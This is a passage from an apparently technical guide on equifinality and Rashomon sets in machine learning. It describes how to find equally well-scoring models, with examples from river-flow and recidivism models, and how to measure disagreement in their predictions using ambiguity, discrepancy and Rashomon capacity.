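Daily river flows need different treatment, because errors on neighbouring days are similar and a few floods can dominate the score. Knoben and colleagues cite a basin where 10 of roughly 4,000 time steps accounted for about 70% of the total error. Leaving out one storm could change how the models rank.

Knoben and colleagues took this into account in a new analysis of the 36 process-based models. The models range from a single store of water with one parameter to six stores with up to 15 parameters, and each had been calibrated on ten years of flow and tested on another ten. For the best model in each basin, they recalculated the Kling–Gupta score 1,000 times, each time using whole years drawn at random, with replacement, from the test period. They counted a model as equal to the best if its score exceeded the 5th percentile of these recalculated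 scores. The method worked in 555 of the 559 basins.

The resulting tolerance varied with the river. On the Satsop River in Washington State, where the flow follows a regular seasonal pattern, only a handful of models scored close enough to the best to count as equal. At Millers Creek in Texas, where irregular floods dominate the record, all 36 did, as they did in six other basins. One model tied with the best in 362 basins, more than any other model, although it had the top score in only slightly more than 70.

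Knoben and colleagues found that almost every model had the top score in at least one basin. After allowing for sampling error, however, they needed only four models to include one tied with the best in 95% of basins, and ten to do so in every basin. With a score that emphasizes low flows, they needed eight and 19 models, which only partly overlapped with the first group.

These counts may overstate the number of ties. Knoben and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated an interval only for the best model and treated the other scores as exact, so a model could count as tied by chance. Their method also does not compare models year by year. Models often do poorly in the same years, so the gap between two models' scores may vary much less than either score. Recalculating the gap in every resample would account for this.

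### When the best validation score is partly luck

The reference model is usually the one with the best validation score, so any luck in that score also shifts the cut-off for ties. Suppose 100 configurations all have a true accuracy of 85%, and their validation scores vary independently with a standard error of 0.8 points. On average, the best of them will score about 87%. If only configurations within one point of that score count as tied, about a tenth will qualify, although all 100 are equally good. In practice the configurations share validation cases, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't change its direction.

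Selection can also discard a better model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines overtuning as how much worse the final choice is on new data than the best configuration that led earlier in the search. For example, if three configurations take the lead in turn, with validation errors of 15.0, 14.5 and 14.2 and errors on new data of 15.5, 14.8 and 15.1, the search ends with the third and the overtuning is 15.1 − 14.8, or 0.3. Dividing this by the largest improvement on new data during the search, 15.5 − 14.8, gives a relative overtuning of 0.43. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the configuration the search started with.

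Schneider and colleagues calculated this for tuning runs from seven published collections. They left out the about 38.5% of runs in which tuning had barely improved the score on new data. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 10% had a relative value above 1.

The results for boosted trees were mixed. In two of the collections, they were among the models least prone to overtuning. In a third, with 500 to 5,000 cases per dataset, XGBoost and especially CatBoost, another boosting library, overtuned substantially when the search relied on a single validation set. Switching to five repeats of five-fold cross-validation removed most of the problem. In a statistical model of that collection, this change lowered the odds of overtuning by about 38%, and using 5,000 cases rather than 500 lowered them by about 47%. Longer searches raised the odds, though the increase levelled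 off.

Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which setting aside a further dataset for the final choice made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for tuning. Someone collecting tied models can instead score the leading candidates again with repeated cross-validation on new splits, without holding back any data, and measure the tolerance from those scores. This removes the luck that came from one particular division of the data, though some luck remains because the cases are the same.

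### Keeping the tuning log

The easiest place to find tied models is the search the modeller has already run. For each configuration, the modeller records the hyperparameters, the random seed and the prediction for every held-out case, then applies the tolerance at the end. The paired comparison described above requires these individual predictions, because average scores alone are not enough. Predictions from 6,250 configurations on 2,000 cases take up only about 100 megabytes.

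Most search software looks for the single best configuration, so its log may underrepresent other good ones. Bayesian optimization, for instance, predicts which settings will score well and tests those next, so its trials cluster around the first good region it finds. A distant region with equally good models may appear only once or not at all. Cavus and colleagues, whose work Ewald and colleagues discuss, used the candidates from an automated machine learning system as their collection. Such a collection can show that tied models disagree, but if its models agree, that may be because the search didn't test other regions.

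### Sampling at random and rejecting

Random sampling removes the bias toward one region. In the procedure Ewald and colleagues describe, the modeller draws configurations from a chosen distribution, trains and scores each one, and keeps those whose scores fall within the tolerance of the best score. The kept configurations are a fair sample of the tied ones, weighted by that distribution.

The number of trials needed depends on how rare ties are. If half of all configurations tie, 200 trials produce about 100 tied models. Collecting 100 takes about 100,000 trials if only one configuration in 1,000 ties, and ten-fold cross-validation multiplies the number of training runs by ten. Rare kinds of model are also easy to miss. Even if a sample of 300 tied configurations includes none of a certain kind, that kind could still make up 1% of all tied configurations.

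The ranges and scales of the search also affect which models it collects. Drawing learning rates evenly between 0.0001 and 1 puts 90% of the trials above 0.1, while drawing their logarithms evenly puts 25% there. Neither distribution is the correct one, so a result such as "80% of tied models rely mostly on rainfall" depends on the modeller's sampling plan as well as the data.

With the dataset and seed fixed, each configuration produces one model, so any method that varies only hyperparameters also misses the many equally good models that no configuration produces. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with a two-coefficient linear model fitted to 30 data points. The tied pairs of coefficients fill an ellipse, but changing the strength and type of the penalty reaches only part of it. Changing the seed or resampling the training data can produce some of the missing models.

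### Searching for the boundary of the set

Ewald and colleagues reduced the number of trials with a search algorithm called TruVarImp. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested configuration and gives an interval for the prediction. TruVarImp aims to determine whether each candidate is within the tolerance, whereas Bayesian optimization searches for the best configuration.

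Suppose the lowest error is between 0.150 and 0.154. With a 5% tolerance, the cut-off must lie between 0.1575 and 0.1617. A candidate with a predicted error of 0.153 to 0.157 is in the set, one with 0.165 to 0.175 is out, and one with 0.156 to 0.164 remains undecided. At each step, the algorithm tests the configuration that would most reduce the uncertainty about the undecided candidates and the lowest error. It then updates all the intervals and repeats until the budget runs out.

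Ewald and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets for which they had already scored every candidate. On average, it identified the members of the set more accurately than random trials, ordinary Bayesian optimization and four earlier methods of boundary search. Its advantage over Bayesian optimization is also indirect evidence against relying on a tuning log.

The savings depend on the Gaussian process predicting scores well. A narrow group of good settings may never be tried if it lies in a region where the process predicts poor scores. The theoretical guarantee assumes the process's own settings are fixed, but the practical version re-estimates them at every step. The algorithm also concentrates on uncertain cases, so the configurations it tests are not a representative sample of the set.

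### Listing every sparse tree

For small decision trees, a computer can list the whole Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first method to do this. It scores each tree by the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty λ for every leaf, and includes every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the lowest.

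An existing solver first finds the lowest possible total, which fixes the cut-off. TreeFARMS then builds trees piece by piece and abandons any partial tree whose total is certain to exceed the cut-off. Suppose the lowest total is 0.20, the tolerance is 10% and λ is 0.01, so the cut-off is 0.22. A partial tree has four leaves, and its finished leaves already misclassify 19% of all cases. Its total is at least 0.19 + (4 × 0.01) = 0.23, even if the rest of the tree classifies every case correctly. The algorithm can therefore discard it along with every tree that extends it. The remaining trees share many branches, and storing each branch once saves most of the memory.

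Ordinary methods found little of the set. On a small benchmark called Monk 2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million tied trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 distinct ones, and the other methods, including random forests grown on resampled data, found about 20,000. Most of these trees were not good enough to belong to the set. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the set contained about a trillion trees when the tolerance was 15% and the leaf penalty was small. There are fewer distinct predictions than trees, because two trees can make the same splits in a different order.

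The method handles only single classification trees, so a list of tied trees does not show which forests or boosted models are tied. Xin and colleagues also calculate the error on the training data, and the leaf penalty only partly protects against overfitting. Every input must be a yes-or-no question, so the modeller has to choose a few thresholds in advance for a measurement such as rainfall.

Later work has relaxed some of these limits. The method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists trees in order of score, so the modeller can stop at any point without having fixed the tolerance beforehand. With a fixed tolerance, it was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. The approximate method in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) is faster still but does not guarantee a complete list. On a dataset of 5,000 cases, it took 35 seconds and 0.3 gigabytes of memory, compared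 with 34 hours and 22 gigabytes for SORTeD.

*ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first exact method that works directly with numerical inputs. Suppose a split at 20 millimetres of rain misses the cut-off by 30 mistakes, and moving the threshold to 21 millimetres sends only five cases to the other branch. The new split cannot make up the difference, so the algorithm can skip it without testing it. Heile and colleagues found that using only a few thresholds per input can leave out many tied trees, some important inputs and some of the disagreement between models. Listing every tied tree for a few chosen thresholds may therefore underestimate the ambiguity.

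### Recombining the rounds of boosting

A modeller can produce many boosted models with little computation. In *RashomonGB*, Hsu, Brugere and colleagues train several trees on the same residuals in each round of boosting and keep those with nearly equal errors. They build each complete model by taking one retained tree from each round. Keeping two trees per round for ten rounds gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, models. Keeping three would give about 59,000, more than the researchers could store.

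They compared this with training ten separate boosted models from different seeds. Both approaches trained 100 trees in total. On a census dataset of about 1.6 million people, producing one more model's predictions took 0.02 seconds with RashomonGB and 0.4 seconds with a separately trained model.

The larger collection showed disagreement that was not measurable in the smaller one. On a medical dataset, only one of the ten separately trained models met the strictest tolerances, so the measured disagreement was zero. RashomonGB produced many models within the same tolerances, and they disagreed. As the tolerance widened and more of the separately trained models qualified, the two estimates of disagreement converged.

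Still, the 1,024 recombined models have much in common. With two trees to choose from in each round, any two models share half their trees on average, and all the models come from one sequence of residuals. Hsu and colleagues call recombination a local exploration and retraining with new seeds a global one. Small losses can also add up over the rounds. In their theory, a tolerance of ε in each round allows a total of Tε after T rounds, so the modeller must score every assembled model again. The comparison did not vary the hyperparameters on either side, so it does not show how RashomonGB compares with a broad search over configurations.

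Hsu and colleagues also used the extra trees to reduce disagreement. One method favours trees that do well on cases where other trees do badly. The other averages 20 randomly chosen trees in each round, giving more weight to those with lower errors. On 18 datasets, both methods were about as accurate as ordinary retraining. Averaging reduced disagreement more, but made the model 20 times larger.

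In Hsu and colleagues' example, which uses a dataset for detecting epileptic seizures, averaging lowered a disagreement measure from 0.208 to 0.041 and raised accuracy by 0.014. Their formal definition makes this measure the share of cases on which the models fully agree, so a fall would mean more disagreement. But they present the fall as an improvement, so they probably report the share of cases with at least some disagreement.

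### Ties between different kinds of model

Most of these methods compare models of only one kind, but Ewald and colleagues also looked for models of different kinds that score about equally well. They call the result a CASHomon set, from CASH, the abbreviation for "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization". Every model in the set has an error within the tolerance of the error of the best model of any kind.

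They compared six model classes: XGBoost, neural networks, support vector machines, single decision trees grown with the standard CART method, the sparse trees that TreeFARMS lists, and elastic nets. Elastic nets are linear or logistic models with a penalty on their coefficients. They drew 8,000 configurations at random for each class. The XGBoost search varied eight hyperparameters, including the number of trees (1 to 5,000) and the depth (1 to 20).

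Ewald and colleagues used two-thirds of each dataset for selection and the remaining third for testing. They scored every configuration with ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, which requires 100 training runs per configuration and 4.8 million per dataset across all six model classes. For classification they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They treated a model as equal to the best one if its error was no more than 5% higher.

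The appendix gives the number of tied configurations that TruVarImp found in each class. An asterisk marks the class of the best model.

| Dataset | XGBoost | Neural network | Elastic net | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | CART | Sparse tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, yes-or-no inputs | 178* | 66 | 22 | 5 | 15 | 33 | 19 |
| COMPAS, original inputs | 297* | 9 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2 | not run |
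| FICO credit risk | 288* | 2 | 33 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| German credit | 154 | 7 | 61* | 106 | 29 | 0 | not run |
| Breast cancer | 0 | 130 | 234* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car evaluation | 0 | 20* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monk 2 | 0 | 10* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bike rentals | 346* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Synthetic data | 0 | 328* | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | not run |

SVM stands for support vector machine; the linear kind separates classes with a flat boundary and the radial kind with a curved one.

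On six of the nine datasets, models from more than one class tied. On the German credit data, the best model was an elastic net, but the search found more than twice as many tied XGBoost configurations as tied elastic nets. Ewald and colleagues write that the best model always belonged to the most common class, but their figures for this dataset contradict that. On the bike rentals, only XGBoost models tied with the best, and on the breast cancer data, no tree-based model did. A modeller who tried only boosted trees on the breast cancer data could find many configurations with similar scores, all of them outside the tolerance of the best elastic net.

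The counts cover only the configurations tested in the search, which were chosen to locate the boundary. The counts show which classes contain tied models, but the 178 XGBoost configurations in the first row do not mean that about half of all tied models are of that kind.

Ewald and colleagues then examined permutation importance on the COMPAS data with yes-or-no inputs, rescaling each model's importance scores so that its most important input scored 1. For one input, derived from a defendant's number of prior offences, importance was close to 0 or 1 in most of the sparse trees from TreeFARMS, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models in the CASHomon set. An analyst who looked only at sparse trees might conclude that this input is either decisive or useless, while most of the other good models use it moderately. The size of such differences varied among the datasets.

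Part of the contrast may come from how the two sets were defined. TreeFARMS counts wrong answers and penalizes leaves, whereas the CASHomon set uses the Brier score, so a tree that is nearly optimal for TreeFARMS can still give poor probabilities. On Monk 2, some of the trees that tied under the TreeFARMS measure had worse Brier scores than a model that gives every case the same probability.

Monk 2 also shows how a percentage tolerance can fail. A neural network achieved a Brier score of 0, so the 5% tolerance was also 0 and excluded models with even tiny errors. The ten configurations that tied at 0 may all be the same function. Ewald and colleagues did not vary the tolerance on any dataset, so we don't know how quickly model classes would enter or leave the sets at 1% or 10%. They had already scored every candidate, so they could check this without training new models, as could any modeller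 who has kept the scores.

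## Measuring how far equally good models disagree in their predictions

When models tie on test score, the score gives no basis for choosing among them. Whether the choice matters depends on how much their predictions differ.

Most measures of disagreement come from research on classifiers that assess people, such as loan applicants or defendants, but they work equally well for flood predictions. In an invented example, four equally good models predict the probability of a flood on each of ten days, and a forecaster issues a warning when the probability is above 0.5. Each model is wrong on two days, an error rate of 20%.

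| Day | Flood? | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90–0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.60–0.88 |
| 3 | yes | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40–0.75 |
| 4 | yes | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.45–0.70 |
| 5 | no | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40–0.55 |
| 6 | no | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.55 |
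| 7 | no | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.12–0.55 |
| 8 | no | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15–0.55 |
| 9 | no | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05–0.12 |
| 10 | no | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04–0.10 |

### Ambiguity, discrepancy and the range of scores

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, compare the tied models with a baseline h₀, the model that the analyst would otherwise use. Ambiguity is the share of cases to which at least one tied model gives a different label from the baseline's. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that could change if the analyst replaced the baseline with a single tied model. For n cases,

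ambiguity = (1/n) Σ_i max_h 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)]

discrepancy = max_h (1/n) Σ_i 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Ambiguity takes the worst model separately for each case, whereas discrepancy takes one worst model for all the cases together.

With model A as the baseline, switching to model B changes the warning on days 4, 5, 6 and 8. Switching to C changes it on days 3, 4, 5 and 7, and switching to D changes nothing. The discrepancy is therefore 4/10, or 40%. On every day from 3 to 8, at least one model's warning differs from A's, so the ambiguity is 6/10, or 60%.

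Yes-or-no predictions don't show how much the models' probabilities differ. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) defines the viable prediction range for each case as the lowest and highest probability that any tied model gives it. On day 8, this range is 0.15 to 0.55. In the paper's own example, two models with almost the same scores make identical yes-or-no predictions for every case, but one estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%.

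They also redefine ambiguity and discrepancy for probabilities. Two predictions conflict if they differ by at least a threshold, which the analyst chooses to suit the decision. With a threshold of 0.2, the ambiguity in the flood example is 50% (days 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8) and the discrepancy is 30%, because C differs from A by at least 0.2 on three days. Day 2 now counts because D's probability is 0.60 and A's is 0.85, although both lead to a warning. Days 5 and 6 no longer count because the probabilities that changed the warnings differ from A's by less than 0.2, even though they are on the other side of 0.5.

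Hsu and du Pin Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, make the same objection to labels: probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly equal but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Their measure works on each case's probabilities directly:

capacity = 2^C, with C = max_w min_q Σ_h w_h · KL(h(x) ‖ q)

Here w is a set of weights on the tied models, q is a single set of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one set of probabilities is from another. For given weights, q is the set of probabilities closest to the models' predictions, and the capacity uses the weights that make this distance largest. The capacity is 1 if all the models give the same probabilities, and it equals the number of classes if each class has a model that gives it probability 1.

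For 0.49 and 0.51 the capacity is about 1.0002, and for day 8 it is about 1.10. When the outcome is yes or no, the capacity depends only on the lowest and highest probabilities, so the range gives the same information and is easier to read. Capacity is more useful with three or more classes, where no single range describes the spread. For a numerical outcome such as river flow, the modeller can report the range in the outcome's own units.

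### How far tied models can differ

When two classifiers label a case differently, at least one is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two classifiers with 15% error each can disagree on up to 30% of cases, and they reach that limit only if they never make a mistake on the same case. Models A, B and C reach it, since each is wrong on two days, no two are wrong on the same day, and each pair therefore disagrees on four. With a tolerance ε, Marx and colleagues give the limit on discrepancy as ε plus twice the baseline's error.

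Ambiguity has no such limit, because each additional model can be wrong on different cases. If a baseline and six other models each have 15% error, every case can be ambiguous. The six models' mistakes can cover the 85% of cases that the baseline gets right, and all six can be right on the 15% it gets wrong. Marx and colleagues construct a dataset of 100 points on which four linear classifiers, each wrong on 25 points, produce a discrepancy of 50% and an ambiguity of 100%.

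The average pair of models in a large collection cannot disagree quite as often as the worst possible pair. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derive the limit on average disagreement for yes-or-no labels by counting pairs. If r of K models get a case wrong, r(K − r) pairs disagree on it, and the total across cases is largest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible. For 20 models with 15% error, an even spread puts three wrong models on every case, so 3 × 17 = 51 of the 190 pairs disagree, or 27%. As the number of models grows, the limit approaches 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 25.5%.

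For a numerical outcome, let t be the true function and let f and g be two models. Then

mean (f − g)² = mean (f − t)² + mean (g − t)² − 2 · mean [(f − t)(g − t)]

Suppose each model's mean squared distance from the true function is 0.02, in units where the outcome's variance is 1. If the two models deviate from the truth in exactly the same way, the last term cancels the others and their predictions are identical. If their deviations are unrelated, the mean squared difference between their predictions is 0.04. If their deviations are equal and opposite, the last term adds another 0.04, and the mean squared difference reaches its maximum of 0.08. The predictions then typically differ by √0.08, or about 0.28 standard deviations of the outcome.

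A model's distance from the true function is rarely known, because the test error also includes noise. A model with an R² of 0.78 has a mean squared error of 0.22. If noise accounts for 0.20 of that error, the distance is 0.02. But an engineer who can't separate out the noise knows only that the distance is at most 0.22, which raises the limit on disagreement to 0.88, too high to be useful. This problem doesn't arise for a surrogate of a simulator without randomness, because the simulator is the true function and the test error estimates the distance directly.

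Measured disagreement between models gives information about their error even without recorded outcomes. If two models are 0.08 apart, at least one must be 0.02 or more from the truth. Close agreement doesn't show that either model is accurate, because both may make the same mistakes.

### How much a limited search misses

Marx and colleagues calculated ambiguity and discrepancy exactly for linear classifiers. For each person in a dataset, they searched for the most accurate linear classifier that reverses the baseline's label for that person. If its error was within the tolerance, the person counted as ambiguous. On COMPAS arrest data, the baseline was wrong on 32.7% of the training cases. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity 44%. The classifier that produced the 17% discrepancy also disagreed with the baseline on 15% of the test cases, so the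 disagreement was not limited to the training data. Across eight datasets, the ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

They then repeated the COMPAS analysis the way most practitioners would, by fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties and keeping those with good scores. They found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. Varying the hyperparameters missed more than three-quarters of the ambiguous cases.

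Someone with a few hundred tied boosted models has the same problem. Adding tied models to the collection can raise both measures but never lower them, so any search gives only lower limits. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) varies the depth of boosted trees and forests. It also broadens the collection by resampling the training cases, dropping random inputs and adding noise to inputs. Including other kinds of model can help too. On COMPAS, Ewald and colleagues found a higher Rashomon capacity in their mixed collection than among TreeFARMS's sparse trees, and the mixed collection also did better on test data.

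### Running a diversity check

A diversity check tests whether tied models behave differently. The modeller first runs every tied model on the same cases and compares each pair. The table below shows the results for the flood models. The last column gives the root-mean-square difference between the two models' probabilities.

| Pair | Days with different warnings | Typical difference in probability |
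|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.13 |
| A and C | 4 | 0.16 |
| A and D | 0 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 4 | 0.19 |
| B and D | 4 | 0.17 |
| C and D | 4 | 0.21 |

The modeller then chooses a cut-off distance and groups models that are closer together than that. If only the warnings matter, A and D are duplicates, so the four models show three behaviours. If an insurer uses the probabilities to set prices and cares about typical differences of 0.05, all four are distinct.

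A useful way to set the cut-off is to retrain one configuration with several seeds and measure how far apart the predictions are. Two configurations that differ by no more than that are near-duplicates for practical purposes. But if changing the seed alone changes decisions, the modeller should treat the retrained models as separate members of the collection. Every pair within a group should also meet the cut-off, because otherwise a chain of small differences can link models that are far apart.

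Counting distinct behaviours instead of configurations prevents a large group of nearly identical models from hiding disagreement. Suppose 200 configurations with tied test scores fall into groups of 150, 40 and 10 that each behave alike. The largest group might consist of boosted models that trade a lower learning rate for more rounds. Models in the same group disagree on 1% of cases, and models from different groups disagree on 20%. About 60% of the 19,900 pairs lie within a group, so the average disagreement across all pairs is under 9%. Comparing one model from each group gives 20%, which better describes how much predictions depend on the choice of behaviour. The group sizes depend on which hyperparameter settings were searched, so they are not probabilities that a behaviour is correct.

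Ambiguity depends on how many models the modeller collects. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) always keeps the 25 models with the best validation scores. Fixing the number makes ambiguity easier to compare between datasets, but the 25th model may fall outside the tolerance on one dataset, while hundreds of tied models may be left out on another.

The measured disagreement depends as much on the choice of cases as on the choice of models. The comparison doesn't require observed outcomes, so the modeller can run it on the conditions in which the model will be used, including those the record barely covers. For instance, the rainfall-based and soil-moisture-based river models rarely differ much on test days, but their predictions for a violent storm on dry soil are 80 cubic metres per second apart.

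### What a discrepancy of 61.5% means

In *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity*, Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek (2025) measured how much tuning changes predictions on 21 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They trained about 500,000 configurations of each kind of model, except nearest neighbours, which has only one hyperparameter to vary. For each dataset, they recorded the largest share of predicted labels that any configuration changed from those under the software's default settings, and the largest gain in F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

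| Kind of model | Mean discrepancy | Mean gain in F1 from tuning |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.615 | 0.027 |
| Support vector machine | 0.229 | 0.010 |
| Random forest | 0.210 | 0.012 |
| Elastic net | 0.202 | 0.073 |
| Decision tree | 0.139 | 0.011 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.044 | 0.010 |

The 61.5% disagreement figure for XGBoost is a maximum over all configurations, including very poor ones, so equally good models almost certainly disagree on fewer cases. Two classifiers that disagree on 61.5% of cases must have error rates that add up to at least 61.5%. If one of them is the default model and it is wrong on 15% of cases, the other is wrong on at least 46.5%. On these datasets, where one outcome is much more common than the other, always predicting the common outcome would do better.

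The search ranges allowed such models. Cavus and colleagues let XGBoost's penalty α rise to 1,024. With this penalty, a leaf has a value of zero unless its residuals add up to more than α in size. For a yes-or-no outcome, each residual lies between −1 and 1, so at α = 1,024 every leaf with 1,024 cases or fewer has a value of zero. Some of the datasets have little more than 1,000 cases. A model with only such leaves gives every case the same score. This fits Cavus and colleagues' findings that α contributed most to XGBoost's discrepancy and that F1 fell as α rose above 1. The forests' range was similarly wide and allowed a minimum leaf size as large as the whole dataset.

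They conclude that tuning trades consistency for performance, but the table cannot establish this because the configuration with the highest F1 and the one that disagrees most with the default may be different models. Using the default as the baseline is also a problem. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) requires only that a reference model perform satisfactorily, but default XGBoost sometimes doesn't. In those cases, part of the measured discrepancy is improvement over the default.

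Their plot of F1 against discrepancy is more relevant to equifinality. It shows that configurations with the same F1 often differ widely in their discrepancy from the default. On two datasets these differences appear within a single kind of model, and on two others they appear between kinds. Configurations with equal scores can therefore make clearly different predictions. It is less certain how often this happens, because Cavus and colleagues chose datasets for the plot on which the variation was visible. A modeller who has saved the predictions can check this on their own data by removing every configuration outside the tolerance and measuring the discrepancy of the rest from the best model.

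### More tied models do not mean more disagreement

The size of a Rashomon set is not necessarily a good measure of how much its models disagree. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested this on neural networks in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained collections of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each collection: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

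On the three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights usually produced the fewest tied networks, because accuracy varied more, but those networks disagreed on the most cases. Changing the order of the examples or the dropout produced more tied networks, and these mostly agreed, even though a larger collection has more chances to include a conflicting prediction. Apicella and colleagues did not test tree ensembles, but the number of tied configurations is an equally poor measure of disagreement there if many of them are near-copies.

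On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, up to about half the images received different labels from at least two tied networks. Ambiguity can be this high because it counts an image if any two networks in the collection differ on it. A single pair could disagree on at most about 28% of images, since each network was about 86% accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, ambiguity was typically below 20%. Ambiguity also levelled off as the tolerance widened, which suggests that a moderate number of networks already covered most of the disagreement these sources of randomness could produce.

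Singh and Castillo found much less disagreement than the worst case allows. They built simple scoring models to predict whether people released from prisons in Catalonia would return, and collected 78 with similar performance. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models disagreed 9% of the time, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If the models were wrong on about 35% of these cases, as the models that started the search were, the average pair could have disagreed on up to 46%.

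All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people. Disagreement is therefore 9% when measured between a typical pair of models, but about 30% when measured as the share of people on whom any of the models differ. Singh and Castillo point out that their figures describe only the models their procedure found, and that another acceptable model might still reverse a person's prediction. Their models also had to meet requirements on fairness and on the direction of each input's effect, which may have removed some of the disagreement.

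Most of the conflicts involved people whose scores lay close to the threshold, where a small change in score reverses the label. In experiments with artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues similarly found that predictions varied most for unusual cases near the boundary between the classes. Disagreement can also be more common in some groups of people than in others. In data on violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants, a difference that an overall average would have hidden.

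### When the errors move instead of shrinking

Two models can have similar overall errors and still be accurate on different cases. Teodoru and colleagues show this for random forests and boosted trees that replace a simulator of slope stability. The simulator calculates a slope's factor of safety, which is 1 when the slope is about to fail and higher when it is more stable. The researchers started with 300 calculated slopes and added 300 more in one of two ways. One method spread the new slopes evenly over the inputs, such as height and soil strength. The other chose them to even out the factors of safety in the training set, which added unstable slopes and left fewer in the range from 1 to 2.

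Teodoru and colleagues repeated both methods five times and tested each kind of model on two test sets. In every case, the second method, which chose slopes by their factor of safety, lowered the error for factors of safety between 0.5 and 1 and raised it between 1 and 2. For forests on the evenly sampled test set, the typical relative error fell from about 15% with the first method to about 10% with the second in the lower range, and rose from about 8% to about 9% in the upper range. Over the whole range, they could not show a gain for either kind of model, and the boosted trees did slightly worse on one test set.

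These models differ in their training data, not their hyperparameters, and Teodoru and colleagues compared errors without measuring disagreement directly. Still, if the typical errors of two sets of predictions differ by five percentage points, the predictions must typically differ from each other by at least that much. An engineer assessing slopes that are already unstable would prefer a different forest from an engineer designing new slopes. Calculating error and disagreement separately for each range of the outcome reveals this kind of difference, which barely shows in the overall score.

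### When disagreement matters little

Disagreement has no practical effect if it never changes a decision. On day 9 of the flood example, the models' probabilities range from 0.05 to 0.12, and no forecaster would issue a warning at any of these values.

Disagreements on individual days can also cancel out in a total. Models A and C issue different warnings on four of the ten days, but their probabilities add up to 4.55 and 4.56 expected floods. An agency budgeting for the number of flood days could use either model, but the choice matters to a household deciding whether to leave home on day 7, when A gives a flood probability of 0.30 and C gives 0.55.

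Differences between models cancel more fully when their directions are random. If two river models typically differ by 10 cubic metres per second each day, and the differences are independent and average zero, their predictions of the mean flow over a year typically differ by 10/√365, or about 0.5. In practice, differences cancel more slowly because those on neighbouring days tend to be similar. If one model is always 3 cubic metres per second higher, the means differ by 3 over any number of days. Model B's total of 5.05 expected floods reflects a milder consistent difference.

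The modeller should therefore compare the predicted totals themselves, under the conditions in which people will use them. The two river models may agree on annual flow throughout the record because violent storms on dry soil were very rare. In a climate with ten such storms a year, the rainfall-based model would predict about 80 cubic metres per second more than the other model in each, and those differences would add up in the annual total.

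## Checking whether equally good models rely on the same inputs

Two models can make almost the same predictions from different inputs, as the rainfall-based and soil-moisture-based river models do on most recorded days. The difference in inputs still matters to a hydrologist who wants to know what drives the floods and to a planner whose scenario combines heavy rain with dry soil.

### Precipitation or soil moisture in German floods

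Schmidt and colleagues applied the term equifinality, from hydrological modelling, to machine learning. They collected data on 29,248 floods in 374 German catchments between 1950 and 2010 and trained models to predict each flood's peak flow. The 40 inputs included precipitation, soil moisture and temperature over several periods of up to a week before the peak, along with fixed catchment features such as slope and elevation. The soil moisture values came from a process-based simulator, not from measurements.

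Schmidt and colleagues divided the floods by region and season into eight datasets, trained three algorithms on each, and set aside a quarter of the floods for testing. The random forests used the software's default hyperparameters. They started with all 40 inputs, repeatedly dropped the five least important, and kept the smallest set whose cross-validation error was within 1% of the lowest. They also trained 336 neural networks per dataset, with different architectures and training settings, and kept the simplest one whose error was within 1% of the lowest. The third algorithm was a linear regression on combinations of the inputs.

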